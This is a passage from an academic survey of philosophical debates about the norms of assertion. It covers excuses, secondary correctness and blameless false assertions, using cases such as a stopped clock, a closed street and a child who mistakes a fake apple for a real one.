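Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter object that grading assertions twice is needlessly complex. If a practice has a demanding rule but forgives minor violations, its participants need a convention about excuses and rules about how serious each violation is. They also have to keep track of the psychological facts that determine whether a speaker has an excuse. A less demanding rule would spare them this work. Douven likewise thinks it simpler to explain our reactions to reasonable false assertions without "an extra story" about blameless violations.

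Part of the answer is that people already excuse one another for missed appointments and spilled drinks, and a theory of assertion can use that general practice with few added assumptions. Boyd makes the more ambitious claim that every plausible norm of assertion needs a second way of grading assertions.

### Does every norm need a second grade?

Williamson's point that a speaker can blamelessly break even the justification norm applies to other norms too. Boyd argues that, whatever condition a norm sets, a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thinks she meets it will seem to most people to have asserted appropriately in some way. Whoever proposed the norm must then either abandon it or explain this reaction by giving the assertion a second grade.

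The truth norm certainly needs one, because the man at the window breaks it too. Boyd notes that Matthew Weiner appeals to the same structure as DeRose when he defends the truth norm. So the truth norm is no simpler than the knowledge norm, at least for blameless falsehoods.

The justification norm looks more promising, largely because it permits the remark about snow without appealing to excuses. Boyd examines several norms of this type, including two proposed for action rather than assertion, and describes a blameless violation of each.

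| Norm | Condition | How someone could reasonably but wrongly think she meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Lackey's, for assertion | It is reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and she asserts it at least partly for that reason | She has good reason to think that her evidence is stronger than it is |
| Douven's, for assertion | The claim is "rationally credible" to the speaker, which Douven denies of the claim that a lottery ticket will lose | She sensibly thinks that it is rationally credible that her ticket will lose |
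| Mikkel Gerken's, for action | Her warrant for the claim is adequate to her situation, including her alternatives, the urgency and the stakes | She has an alternative that she has no reason to suspect |
| Ram Neta's, for action | She justifiably believes that she knows the claim | She has good reason to think that this belief is justified, but it is not |

Neta makes something close to DeRose's condition for secondary correctness the norm itself. If Boyd is right, we still need a second grade, because a person can be wrong about whether she meets the new condition.

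Boyd's descriptions are brief, and the justification norm deserves a fuller test. Suppose that ten in every thousand patients have a certain infection. A test detects nine of those ten, but it also comes back positive for about 89 of the 990 healthy patients. Only nine of the 98 patients with positive results, or about 9%, are infected. A trainee doctor knows how common the infection is and how accurate the test is, but her textbook, which she has every reason to trust, wrongly says that a positive result makes infection 90% likely. She tells a patient who tested positive, "You have the infection."

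If we judge her reasons by how well the figures support her claim, they were poor, and she broke the justification norm while reasonably thinking she complied. Her assertion then needs a second grade. But a defender of the norm can reply that a trustworthy textbook is itself a good reason to believe the patient is infected, and that she therefore complied.

The reply is reasonable in this case, but to escape Boyd's argument altogether, the defender has to say the same about every such case. She has to hold that anyone who reasonably thinks her reasons are good enough thereby *has* good enough reasons. That claim about justification is controversial, and a person could accept the justification norm without accepting it.

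In two of Boyd's other examples, by contrast, the speakers comply with a norm but seem to assert improperly. In one, which comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that reliably gives him true beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. If beliefs are justified whenever a reliable process produces them, he is permitted to assert what the temperature is. A second grade explains what is wrong with his assertion, because he has no reason to think he complies with the norm.

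In the lottery case, however, if a belief is justified whenever its probability is above some threshold, such as 99%, the friend who says "Your ticket did not win" complies with the justification norm and can easily tell that he does. If his remark is improper, DeRose's second grade cannot explain why, and Boyd's example shows only that this version of the justification norm needs some other supplement.

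Boyd's argument shows that adopting a different norm would not let us do without excuses, but it does not show that all norms are equally simple. Under a factive norm, every honest mistake about a train time needs an excuse, whereas under a justification norm a speaker needs one only if she has misjudged her own reasons. Hill and Schechter can still say that a practice with fewer violations to excuse is simpler to run.

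### Who owes an apology, and who loses credibility?

Some philosophers have looked for evidence of a violation in what speakers do after discovering a mistake. In *Assertion: Just One Way to Take It Back* (2016), Mona Simion quotes Williamson's observation that people apologise for reasonable errors. Someone who misrecognises a stranger may say, "That's Sasha – no, sorry, it's not", and newspapers apologise for errors in earlier editions. If speakers owe apologies for honest mistakes, perhaps they have broken a rule.

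Kvanvig thinks that people who blamelessly assert something false owe no apology. In his example, Randy has studied music all his life and says that no moderately well-known piece of group music in the United States has one part in 15/16 time and another in 17/16. Michael plays him one by the band King Crimson. Randy says, "I was wrong, I take it back," and Kvanvig thinks this is exactly right, whereas an apology would be "unctuous and overwrought". Billy Bob, by contrast, reads a tabloid headline and announces that George Bush is a communist. When a friend tells him not to trust tabloids, he ought to apologise. On Kvanvig's account, only Billy Bob broke the norm, because Randy takes back only the content of his assertion, while Billy Bob takes back the act of asserting it.

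Simion replies that content alone cannot be taken back. A person can assert, promise or ask about the same content, which commits her to nothing until she does something with it. Simion concludes that Randy must be withdrawing his assertion too. Kvanvig answers that Randy is withdrawing the belief that led him to speak, and a belief is a commitment even though it is not a speech act.

Simion's other point, that blame can explain the contrast between Randy and Billy Bob, matters more than this exchange. A driver whose well-maintained speedometer has just broken may speed without being to blame, but a driver who relied on his three-year-old son to read the speedometer would be at fault. Randy is like the first driver and Billy Bob is like the second. Both drivers broke the speed limit, so the difference between Randy and Billy Bob gives us no reason to think that only one of them broke the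 norm of assertion.

Apologies are an unreliable guide to whether a speaker has broken a norm. People say "sorry" when they bump into someone, whether or not they could have avoided it, and a speaker may owe more to a listener who relied on her than to one who was merely chatting. Magnell and Dahl (2026) propose in *Epistemic apologies* that an epistemic apology serves to provide a basis for repair between someone who has violated an epistemic norm and the victim of the violation. Their account fits the difference between Randy's conversation and a newspaper's correction, since readers rely on a newspaper for information. But it presupposes that the person apologising has broken a norm, so it cannot be used to decide whether a reasonable false assertion breaks one. Kvanvig claims only a defensive role for his own distinction, which is to block the inference from a speaker's admission of a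 lapse to the knowledge norm, and the example of Randy is good enough for that.

Loss of trust might be better evidence, since it does not depend on manners. Weiner argues in *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony* that a norm exists whenever two conditions hold. First, people who perform a certain kind of act should lose a power if the act lacks some property. Second, people who perform acts of that kind typically intend to keep using that power. For example, a motorist who keeps breaking traffic laws may lose his licence.

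Weiner applies this to testimony, in which a speaker tells people something to give them a reason to believe it. A person who testifies falsely was either insincere or mistaken. Insincerity casts doubt on anything else she says. A mistake suggests that she is unreliable on the topic and that she lacks "circumspection", the habit of testifying only on topics she is competent to discuss. In either case, listeners have less reason to believe her next time. Anyone who goes on giving testimony wants people to believe it, so Weiner counts this loss of credibility as a sanction.

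Weiner once used secondary propriety to defend the truth norm, but he says that it does not apply to norms of this kind. Like Toby, the speaker incurs the penalty even if she reasonably thought she was complying. If listeners should spare speakers who reasonably believed they were complying, then the norm was always to testify only when one reasonably believes one's testimony is true.

But listeners probably *should* spare such speakers. When the cat owner's friend hears about the burglary, he has no reason to doubt what she tells him about her pets in future. Weiner acknowledges that a speaker who follows her evidence demonstrates competence even when it misleads her, so the norm behind the sanction may require justification and not truth. He suggests a defender of the truth norm could reply that listeners can more easily learn whether a claim was true than what evidence the speaker had.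 That would make falsehood a convenient sign that a speaker is unreliable, but it would not show that a listener who knows about the burglary should trust the cat owner less. Weiner also claims to have found only *a* norm of testimony, so a factive norm with no such penalty could still apply to the same assertion.

### Factive norms and incompatible permissions

None of these disputes would matter much to defenders of factive norms if the norms themselves were incoherent. Rosenkranz (2021), in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, argues that they are, or that they lead to "intolerable combinations of verdicts". The standard knowledge account, as he presents it, makes three claims:

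- One ought not to assert something without knowing it.
- If one knows something, and would still know it while asserting it, one may assert it.
- One may assert something only if one knows it.

His example is Rudy Giuliani's assertion that there was widespread voter fraud. Giuliani did not know this, because there was no widespread fraud, but he did know that he was asserting it. The problem arises as follows:

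1. Giuliani knows that he is asserting that there was fraud, and would still know it if he said so. He may therefore say, "I am asserting that there was fraud."
2. He does not know that there was fraud, so he ought not to assert that there was.
3. If an act is permissible, it must be permissible to do it while also doing everything one ought to do. So Giuliani may say "I am asserting that there was fraud" while *not* asserting that there was.
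4. In that situation his report would be false, and he would not know it. The account therefore permits him to assert something without knowing it, which it also forbids.

The same argument works if we replace knowledge with truth. A second grade does not help, because the conflict is between primary verdicts and does not depend on anyone making a reasonable mistake.

The third step is the weak point. A thief is permitted to confess, "I stole the money", even though he ought not to have stolen it. It does not follow that he would be permitted to confess if he had not stolen it. His permission seems to depend on what he has actually done, and Giuliani's permission to report his own assertion could depend on the same kind of fact.

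Williamson's version of the account avoids the contradiction by judging permission separately for each claim. Rosenkranz objects with another example. Suppose Donald Trump knows that if anyone near him uses Biden's name, he will assert that the election was stolen. He cannot state this without using Biden's name. Under the account, he may state it because he knows it. Rosenkranz argues that a factive account must then also permit him to state it *truly*. But if his statement is true, he will go on to assert that the election was stolen, which he does not know and may not assert. Trump could have avoided this by keeping quiet, whereas Giuliani had already made his false assertion, so this example is harder to dismiss than the first. A defender could still insist that permission to make one statement is not permission for everything that follows from making it.

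Rosenkranz prefers a norm that is not factive, on which one ought not to assert something if one is in a position to know that one does not know it. The man at the window was not in that position, so he was permitted to speak. His assertion merely missed its aim, which Rosenkranz takes to be knowledge, whereas Marsili suggested truth. Hawthorne and Stanley would excuse a speaker for breaking the knowledge norm under a very similar condition. Rosenkranz builds this condition into the norm itself, much as Douven recommended.

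Boyd's argument also applies to this norm. Rosenkranz thinks that the friend who says "Your ticket did not win" is in a position to know that he does not know it. But suppose a philosophy teacher he has good reason to trust has persuaded him that people can know such things from the odds alone. The friend then breaks Rosenkranz's norm while reasonably thinking that he complies with it, and he needs an excuse just as the man at the window does under the knowledge norm.

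## A stopped clock, and the speaker who ought to answer

Each version of the excuse implies that a speaker who reasonably breaks the knowledge norm deserves no blame. Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, objects that this verdict is too weak, because some of these speakers *ought* to say what they say. In his main example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, Jones glances at his trusty wall clock, which reads 2:05. Someone asks him the time, and he answers, "It's 2:05." It is 2:05 in the afternoon, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. In this Gettier case, Jones is right only by luck, so he has broken the knowledge norm. The norm's defenders say that he has an excuse.

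But suppose Jones had looked at the stopped clock and then refused to answer, for no particular reason. Schechter thinks we would criticise him for refusing, and the fact that he had an excuse for answering does not explain why. If a driver's car breaks down on the way to the airport, he has an excuse for not meeting his friend there. It does not follow that he ought to have left his friend waiting, or that anyone would have criticised him for turning up.

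Schechter adds that Jones is under as much pressure to answer as he would be if he knew the time. Schechter imagines a twin Jones whose situation is the same except that his clock works. Both men would be equally open to the same criticism if they kept quiet.

Jones was lucky, but Schechter doubts that this matters much, because knowledge can also involve luck and error. Someone who wins a history of the dodo in a raffle can learn from it that the first recorded mention of the bird was in 1598. Someone who miscounts twelve chairs as eleven still knows that there are fewer than thirty. The raffle winner was lucky to get the book, whereas Jones was lucky to be right, but Schechter can't see why anything important should depend on such a subtle difference.

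His other example takes place over three days. On Monday a passer-by asks Smith, who knows the area well, for the fastest way to Thayer Street. Smith knows the answer and tells her to turn right on Benefit Street and then left on Waterman Street. On Tuesday he gives another passer-by the same directions, unaware that a problem with a water main has closed Benefit Street. On Wednesday the street is open again, and he directs a third passer-by the same way. He complies with the knowledge norm on Monday and Wednesday and breaks it on Tuesday. Yet Schechter thinks Smith ought to give these directions on all three days, and that refusing would be equally bad each time.

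A defender of the knowledge norm might reply that if the street could so easily have been closed, Smith did not know the fastest route on Monday either. Schechter therefore suggests a version in which the three days are months apart and the water main's break is not a fluke. Smith's case is also a problem for the truth norm, since his directions on Tuesday are false. Jones told the truth, so his case counts only against the knowledge norm.

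### Williamson's derivative norms

Schechter tests his objection on the most sophisticated general account of excuses he knows of, which Williamson gives in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios*. Williamson derives two further norms from any primary norm. If the primary norm is that people should keep their promises, the secondary norm is that they should be the sort of people who keep promises, and the tertiary norm is that in any given situation they should do what that sort of person would do.

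Suppose Bill has promised some money to a friend. Unknown to him, the friend and a woman called Mary are perfectly disguised as each other, and he gives the money to Mary. In this example, from *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, Bill breaks his promise but does what a promise-keeper would do in his place. Williamson holds that complying with this tertiary norm gives a person an excuse, and usually a better one if he also complies with the secondary norm, but does not justify what he did. *Finding Excuses for J=K* (Heil 2022) quotes Williamson calling excuses "pleas in mitigation of the offence".

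Williamson also says that derivative norms usually have less force than the norm they come from. For example, someone with no respect for the law may, by accident, never break it. There is something bad about being that sort of person, but he has committed no crime.

Williamson's secondary norm is easy to confuse with DeRose's secondary correctness, but they evaluate different things.

| Term | What it evaluates | Condition |
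|---|---|---|
| DeRose's secondary correctness | An assertion | The speaker reasonably thinks that she is complying with the norm |
| Williamson's secondary norm | A person | She is generally disposed to comply with the norm |
| Williamson's tertiary norm | An act | It is what someone with that disposition would do in the situation |

A habitual bluffer who has just looked at a clock may reasonably think he knows the time. If he states the time, his assertion is secondarily correct in DeRose's sense, but he violates Williamson's secondary norm because he often asserts things he does not know.

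The opposite combination causes trouble for Williamson. Heil discusses an example by Jessica Brown in which Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport. Anna has often driven there, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a pile-up on the motorway gridlocks the whole town. Bertrand is busy flirting at an office party and wishfully decides that half an hour will be enough, which it would not be even in normal traffic.

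Suppose Bertrand tells his colleague, "It takes half an hour to get to the airport." He has no good reason to think that he knows this, so his assertion is not secondarily correct. But if he is normally careful, he is the sort of person who asserts only what he knows, and whatever he does is trivially something that such a person would do. Taken literally, the tertiary norm gives Bertrand the same excuse as Anna. Williamson himself admits that his condition may be "unhelpfully weak" because even reliable people have lapses.

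Heil repairs the account by considering particular ways of coming to know things instead of a general disposition. Estimating a journey's time from many earlier journeys is a way of coming to know it, and wishful thinking is not, so Anna has an excuse and Bertrand does not. On this version, Jones keeps his excuse because people ordinarily learn the time by looking at a clock that seems to be working.

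Dykstra, by contrast, challenges Williamson's argument in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* Williamson argues that complying with the tertiary norm only excuses a belief, and he relies on cases in which a belief satisfies that norm but seems unjustified. Dykstra argues that once we state the norm carefully, these beliefs do not satisfy it, so Williamson needs some other reason to deny that complying with it can *justify* a belief. If something similar is true of assertion, Jones may not need an excuse.

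### Three constraints on the excuse

Schechter thinks that an adequate account of Jones's excuse must meet three constraints:

- It must explain why Jones ought to answer, not just why he is blameless for answering.
- It must explain why he ought to answer just as strongly as he would if he knew the time.
- It must fit a general account of norms, and not rely on a kind of excuse that exists only for assertion.

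Williamson's account meets the third constraint, since it also covers promises and laws. Schechter argues that it provides at best a weak obligation to answer:

1. Jones is the sort of person who asserts only what he knows, and that sort of person would look at the clock and say "It's 2:05." He therefore complies with the secondary and tertiary norms, which may explain why he is blameless.
2. The knowledge norm forbids some assertions but never requires one. The tertiary norm derived from it does not require one either, so Jones could have complied with it by keeping quiet.
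3. To explain why he ought to speak, Williamson could add a general norm of helpfulness, which tells people to answer reasonable questions about the time. Jones should then do what a helpful person who asserts only what she knows would do, and she would say "It's 2:05."
4. But this obligation depends partly on a tertiary norm, which has less force than a primary norm. Breaking a promise is much worse than failing to do what a promise-keeper would do.
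5. Jones should therefore be under a weaker obligation to answer than his twin, and Smith should be under a weaker obligation on Tuesday than on Monday. Schechter thinks that both of these predictions are wrong.

Williamson's position may be worse than this. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* argues that one norm can take precedence over another without being weightier, as when one derives from the other. Jones faces such a conflict, because the knowledge norm forbids the answer that the tertiary norm and helpfulness together require. If the knowledge norm takes precedence as the primary norm, he ought not to answer at all.

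*Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* considers a similar complaint about beliefs, that "excuses are not enough" for people who have done everything right from their own point of view. In an example it quotes from the philosopher Marcia Baron, a colleague tells Baron that nobody blames her for not doing a task, because she had given birth only weeks before. If the task was never her job, she will not be happy to be excused, since she did nothing wrong. The paper replies that an excuse can be a more positive status than it sounds. If Bill gave Mary the money merely because it suited him, he would deserve no credit for doing what a promise-keeper would do. The paper therefore requires the person to exercise a real ability, such as good eyesight or memory.

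This makes excusing Jones sound less grudging, because he read the clock competently. But being good at reading a clock does not oblige anyone to tell other people what it shows, so the proposal does not meet the first constraint.

### Could the obligation come from helpfulness alone?

A defender of the knowledge norm could stop trying to derive Jones's obligation to answer from his excuse, and say instead that he ought to answer because people ought to help one another. The excuse would then explain only why he is not to blame for breaking the knowledge norm when he answers.

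Schechter first considers a version based on politeness. It fails because Jones could politely say, "I'm very sorry, I cannot help." It also doesn't cover a stranger who is frantically looking around for a clock but hasn't asked Jones anything. Helpfulness covers both cases, but Schechter has three objections to treating it as a separate consideration. It is simpler to explain closely related facts with one consideration than with two. Helpfulness might also explain the evidence for the knowledge norm, which would make that norm redundant. And if the knowledge norm exists because assertion serves to pool knowledge, Jones's reason to answer probably has the same source, since answering questions helps people pool knowledge.

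The appeal to simplicity is not very strong, because a reason for doing something is often separate from the rules for doing it properly. A driver's reason for getting to work, for example, does not explain the speed limit. The worry that the knowledge norm would be redundant is more serious, but the argument is incomplete until someone shows that helpfulness can explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd. The last objection affects only those who derive the norm from the purpose of assertion. Even they could say that this purpose gives people a reason to speak and that the knowledge norm limits how they may pursue that purpose.

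### What Smith should do and what it is reasonable for him to do

The comparison between the three days also depends on what we mean by "ought". Littlejohn's *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology* (2018) contrasts objectivists, who accept norms such as "You shouldn't believe something unless it is true", with subjectivists, who think all genuine norms concern how a person's beliefs relate to the rest of her mental life. An objectivist about assertion can say that Smith should not have sent Tuesday's passer-by along Benefit Street, even though doing so was reasonable. A water company engineer who overheard him would certainly tell him not to. If Smith had refused to help, the passer-by might have asked someone better informed, so in that respect refusing would not have been equally bad on all three days.

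A refusal on Tuesday would still have reflected as badly on *Smith* as one on Monday. He had just as much reason to think that he should answer, so refusing would have been equally unreasonable. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* quotes Littlejohn's remark that a person with this sort of excuse can be "an excellent processor of reasons, albeit an imperfect detector of them". If Smith had refused on Tuesday, he would have processed his apparent reasons badly, which explains why we would criticize him as strongly as on Monday. The same explanation applies to actions of every kind.

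The nurse with the mislabeled bottle is in a similar position. Suppose a second nurse has a bottle containing the right drug. If both nurses refused for no reason to give their patients the injection, we would criticise them equally. But it would be odd to infer that no rule forbids giving patients the wrong drug. Schechter could answer that the first nurse also did what she ought to do, but that would rely on the controversial view that blameless ignorance removes an obligation.

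Jones is a harder case for the knowledge norm. If the person asking him the time has an appointment at 2:15, she will be just as punctual whether she asks Jones or his twin. A bystander who knows that it is 2:05 has no reason to stop him from answering, even if she knows that his clock is broken. The remaining difference is that the twin can give his listener knowledge and Jones cannot, and this seems to make little difference to whether he should answer. A supporter of the truth norm can accept this, because Jones's answer would be true. A supporter of the knowledge norm can point out that a bystander who knew only that the clock had stopped would tell him not to rely on it.

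Another reply draws on Williamson's argument in *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief* that words like "may" and "must" are a poor guide to norms because they depend on which possibilities speakers treat as relevant. His example is a rule against dancing in the library. Alexandria is working there, so we would say that she may not dance. But we would also say that she may leave the library and dance, and after that it sounds wrong to say that she may not dance, even though the rule has not changed. Williamson therefore prefers to state a norm by saying what counts as complying with it.

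Applied to Jones, this means "He ought to answer" may be true if we consider situations in which his clock works, as he has every reason to think it does, and may be false if we hold fixed that the clock has stopped. Either way, his actual answer violates the knowledge norm. A defender of the norm can therefore accept Schechter's sentence without giving up the norm. However, Schechter says he needs only the weaker claim that answering is a *good* thing for Jones to do, and a point about the word "ought" does not explain why it would be.

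### Assertion without a norm of its own

Schechter concludes that we have reason to reject the knowledge norm, but he does not want to replace it with the justification norm, because he thinks even an unjustified assertion can be proper. In his example, Robinson believes, by wishful thinking, that there is life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. When someone asks him whether there is life beyond Earth, he says, "Yes, there is life on Europa." In Schechter's view, Robinson's mistake is in believing this, not in saying it. He compares Robinson to someone who reasons validly from premises she should not have believed, and who makes no further mistake in drawing her conclusion.

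Schechter admits that few philosophers share his view of Robinson. The comparison with inference also leaves out the listener, who may now believe there is life on Europa because Robinson said so.

If Jones, Smith and Robinson all speak properly, then proper assertion does not require knowledge, truth or justification. Schechter thinks it does not require belief either, which counts against the belief norm. A physics tutor might properly say something she knows to be false because her student would get lost if she added every qualification. In an emergency, a false statement may be the quickest way to help. He suspects there is no special norm of assertion, only general principles of communication like those Grice described, such as the principle that people should say whatever is most helpful in the context. If he is right, Jones and his twin have the same obligation to answer, and neither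 needs an excuse.

Schechter acknowledges that this view needs a lot more work. Without a special norm, we need another way to distinguish assertion from other speech acts. We also need another way to explain the evidence for the knowledge norm, such as the fact that it is improper to say "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds.

Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, tries to explain that evidence with two claims. A speaker who sincerely asserts something acts on her belief that it is true, and people should not act on "epistemically faulty" beliefs. If the odds alone are not a good enough basis for believing that a ticket lost, the friend who relies on them to say it lost acts on a faulty belief. He breaks a norm that applies to all actions, not just assertions. Greenberg leaves out insincere assertions and attributes their faults to deception.

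Greenberg thinks several earlier attempts to do without a special norm fail. Pagin appeals to the moral rule against misleading listeners, but the problem with the lottery claim is the speaker's evidence, not his honesty. Bernard Williams says that we can object to an assertion because the belief it expresses is false, but this objection to the belief does not explain why the speaker shouldn't have *said* it. Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach argue that we must believe only what we know and must assert only what we believe, so we must assert only what we know. But the first "must" is epistemic and the second is moral, so the conclusion does not follow in either sense without further assumptions.

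Greenberg's norm counts against Robinson, whom Schechter defends, because a belief based on wishful thinking is faulty if any belief is. The verdict on Jones depends on what "faulty" means. If it covers every belief that falls short of knowledge, Jones should not have acted on his belief about the time and needs an excuse. If it covers only beliefs without good enough reasons, he doesn't need one. Greenberg accepts that most of the debate about assertion can continue in this form. Schechter's objection can continue too, because if Jones himself has an appointment at 2:15, he ought to hurry to it whether or not his clock is working.

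## A child who lacks the concept of knowledge

Under the knowledge norm, DeRose's secondary correctness requires a reasonable belief that one knows. The man at the window, Jones and Smith are adults who can form such a belief, but Mikkel Gerken objected in 2011 that small children cannot. In his example, retold in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, a young child takes a realistic fake apple for a real one and acts on her mistake. She may be unable to think "I know there is an apple on the table", let alone reasonably believe it. Yet she seems no more to blame than an adult who makes the same mistake.

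Gerken used this example against the knowledge norm for action, which Hawthorne and Stanley defend. In *Discursive justification and skepticism*, Gerken (2012) argues that the norm of assertion has a similar structure, and the example is easy to adapt to assertion. If the child says "There's an apple on the table", she breaks the knowledge norm and fails DeRose's condition for breaking it blamelessly.

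A defender of the knowledge norm can say that secondary correctness is only one way of avoiding blame. But then she has to explain how else the child avoids it, and she faces Gerken's charge that excuses can protect any norm from any counterexample. If she excuses the adult because he reasonably thinks he knows, and excuses the child only because the child would otherwise be a counterexample to the norm, she has no principle that covers both.

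The objection has less force against the truth norm. Under that norm, the child need only reasonably think that her claim is true, and perhaps anyone who believes that there is an apple on the table already thinks this. But if thinking this requires a concept of truth, the objection applies to the truth norm too.

### Can small children think about knowledge?

Gerken's evidence about children comes from the false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put a toy in a box and leave. Someone then moves the toy, and an experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Young children tend to point to where the toy really is. Gerken thinks a good explanation is that they lack the concept of belief, and he takes this as evidence that they cannot think of themselves as knowing things either.

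The second step is doubtful. According to Schechter, the knowledge norm is often accompanied by the view that people acquire the concept of knowledge before the concept of belief. If that view is right, a child could fail the test and still be able to think that she knows something. *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims* also provides some direct evidence. In that study, the incorrect claims came from speakers who had not been able to see what they claimed to know. Older preschoolers rejected these claims, but so did a considerable proportion of the younger ones, who also gave valid explanations. The ability seems to develop gradually between about three and four.

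Gerken can reply by choosing a younger child, since he needs only one speaker who cannot think about knowledge. But the younger the child, the less clear it is that she asserts anything. A toddler who says "Apple!" may be asking for an apple or practising the word. On Williamson's view, her utterance is an assertion only if the knowledge norm applies to it, so his supporters could deny that she asserts anything. It would be hard to believe, though, that a child asserts nothing when she says "There's an apple in the basket" and her parents regularly rely on what she tells them.

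### Justification, excuse and exemption

*Excusing Prospective Agents* (Boult, 2016) sets out three ways of defending a person who seems to have done something wrong. Clayton Littlejohn adapted them from the philosopher Peter Strawson.

- **Justification.** The person had sufficient reason for what he did. The man who shouts "That is your train" has one, because he is helping his companion to catch it.
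- **Excuse.** The norm applied to the person and he broke it without sufficient reason, but he responded well to the reasons he seemed to have. The man who mistakes foam for snow is in this position.
- **Exemption.** The person lacks the capacities that he would need for others to hold him responsible. In Boult's example, Jim has had a severe stroke and takes every cup of coffee for a bowl of soup. If he says "That's soup", it would be a mistake to ask whether he has been careful enough.

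"Justification" here means a reason that makes an *act* right overall, not a reason for believing something, as it does in the justification norm.

Littlejohn's notion of an excuse implies some credit. The man at the window and Jim are both blameless, but only the man at the window has reasoned well. Boult thinks young children are neither excused nor exempt. Junior, who is about three, sees a convincing fake apple in the basket where the apples usually are and believes it is real. Suppose he tells his mother there is an apple in the basket. In Boult's view, excusing him would credit him with too much responsibility, and exempting him would credit him with too little.

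### Evidence and eyesight

The smallest change to DeRose's account would be to stop requiring a belief about knowledge. Perhaps it is enough that the speaker's evidence *would* support such a belief, whether or not he can form it. Williamson's test is whether it is very probable on the speaker's evidence that he knows, and it can be read this way. Junior's evidence is as good as an adult's, since he sees what looks exactly like an apple where apples usually are.

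Gerken answers that this support has too little to do with Junior. We normally excuse people because they have done something creditable in unlucky circumstances, and a person can have evidence without doing anything with it. Suppose Junior's sister has also seen the fake, but says "There's an apple in the basket" only because this usually stops him crying. She would have said it even if the basket had been empty. Her evidence supports "She knows" as strongly as his supports "He knows", but it does not explain why she spoke, so it is a poor excuse.

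Not every excuse requires merit. Williamson counts being distraught with grief as an excuse, although of a different kind. But Gerken is right about the sister, and the obvious remedy is to require the speaker to speak *because of* the evidence, as Junior does. His assertion then has a weakened form of secondary correctness, because there is good reason to think that it complies with the norm and he makes it on that basis, although he cannot think about the norm himself.

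Another repair uses Williamson's derivative norms, which concern what a person disposed to comply would do. They don't require Junior to have any opinion about his own knowledge. When he sees the fake, he says what a person who asserts only what she knows would say. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* recommends this reply to Gerken's objection, but notes that someone might do the same thing by luck. Requiring the speaker to *be* that sort of person excludes too many people. Someone who has broken promises for years and has just begun to reform is not yet a reliable promise-keeper, but he can still have an excuse for breaking one, and a small child's character may be no more settled than his.

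Small children can meet the paper's own condition, which is to exercise an ability such as sight or memory. The paper concedes that this explanation of Junior's excuse may apply only to beliefs, since good eyesight is not a moral virtue, whereas Williamson wanted a single account for promises, laws and beliefs. This concession seems larger than necessary. The nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabeled bottle is excusable partly because she read the label correctly, and reading is not a moral virtue either.

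Eyesight explains why Junior's belief is sensible, but it is not quite enough for assertion, because a child with perfect eyesight might still say whatever came into his head. He also needs to be able to say that there is an apple when he sees one and to refrain when he doesn't. A child can have this ability without a concept of knowledge, much as he can walk without a concept of balance. This repair gives Junior the most credit, because it is based on how he came to speak, and he did that well. It is still not secondary correctness in DeRose's sense, since Junior does not take his assertion to comply with anything.

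### Ignorance of the rule

On Kelp and Simion's account, a person can be blamelessly ignorant without having any belief about whether she is complying with a norm. Someone who is learning Uno as she plays may know that she hasn't heard all the rules, and have no opinion about whether she is keeping them. A child who lacks the concept of knowledge has no opinion about whether he is keeping the knowledge norm, because he cannot represent it. If he is not to blame for lacking the concept, he is not to blame for breaking the norm.

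The account gives a principled answer to Gerken, because it applies to card games as well as assertions. In *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, Gerken and Petersen include it among the accounts of excuses that defenders of knowledge norms have begun to develop, but they think the appeal to excuses is still highly controversial.

If Junior is blameless because he cannot represent the knowledge norm, then he is also blameless when he earnestly announces, without looking, that there is a lion in the basket. That may be the right verdict about blame, since few people would blame a three-year-old for saying this, but the explanation doesn't distinguish a wild claim from a sensible mistake. Boult points out that even an adult would be blameless for believing in the apple, so Junior's age should not explain his innocence. Ignorance of the rule frees him from blame, but it doesn't give his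 assertion secondary correctness or anything like it.

### Being wrong and never having considered the matter

The adult's ignorance and the child's correspond to two kinds that the philosopher Rik Peels distinguishes. A person is *disbelievingly* ignorant of a truth if she believes that it is false. She is *deeply* ignorant of it if she doesn't believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment about it. Peels argues that both kinds can excuse a person fully. In his example, a father with no indication that anything is wrong gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned.

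Suppose instead that the father has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood. He finds the bar already open, but remembers that his family often leaves chocolate half eaten, so he gives it to her. Peels thinks he is now partly to blame, though less than if he had known about the poison. He has suspended judgment, which gives him at most a partial excuse.

Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, turn this classification into a logic. They represent a person's thinking by a set of possible worlds, the situations she considers possible. In each world a statement may be true, false or neither, where "neither" means that she is not considering it. They define an operator *I* for excusable ignorance, where *Ip* holds in the actual world if *p* is true there and is not true in any other world she considers.

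Let *p* be "I do not know that there is an apple in the basket." Junior, an adult visitor and a suspicious visitor have all seen the fake, so *p* is true of each of them. Each is wondering whether lunch will be soon, and therefore considers one world in which it will be and one in which it won't.

| Speaker | *p* in the actual world | *p* if lunch is soon | *p* if lunch is not soon | Does *Ip* hold? |
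|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult visitor, who is sure that he knows | True | False | False | Yes (disbelieving ignorance) |
| Junior, who has never considered whether he knows | True | Neither | Neither | Yes (deep ignorance) |
| Suspicious visitor, who thinks the apple may be wax | True | True | False | No |

With only two truth values, *p* would have to be true or false in the worlds Junior considers, so the model would imply that he has a view about his own knowledge. The third value avoids this. The single operator reflects that neither Junior nor the adult visitor considers any situation in which *p* is true.

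The logic also represents how an excuse can end. Suppose the host tells the adult visitor, "You don't know that." The usual model of an announcement deletes the worlds in which it isn't true, which here would remove both of the worlds about lunch. With no other world left in which *p* could be true, *Ip* would still hold, as if the visitor had heard nothing. Kubyshkina and colleagues instead add a world in which *p* is true, so *Ip* fails and the visitor has no full excuse if he repeats his claim.

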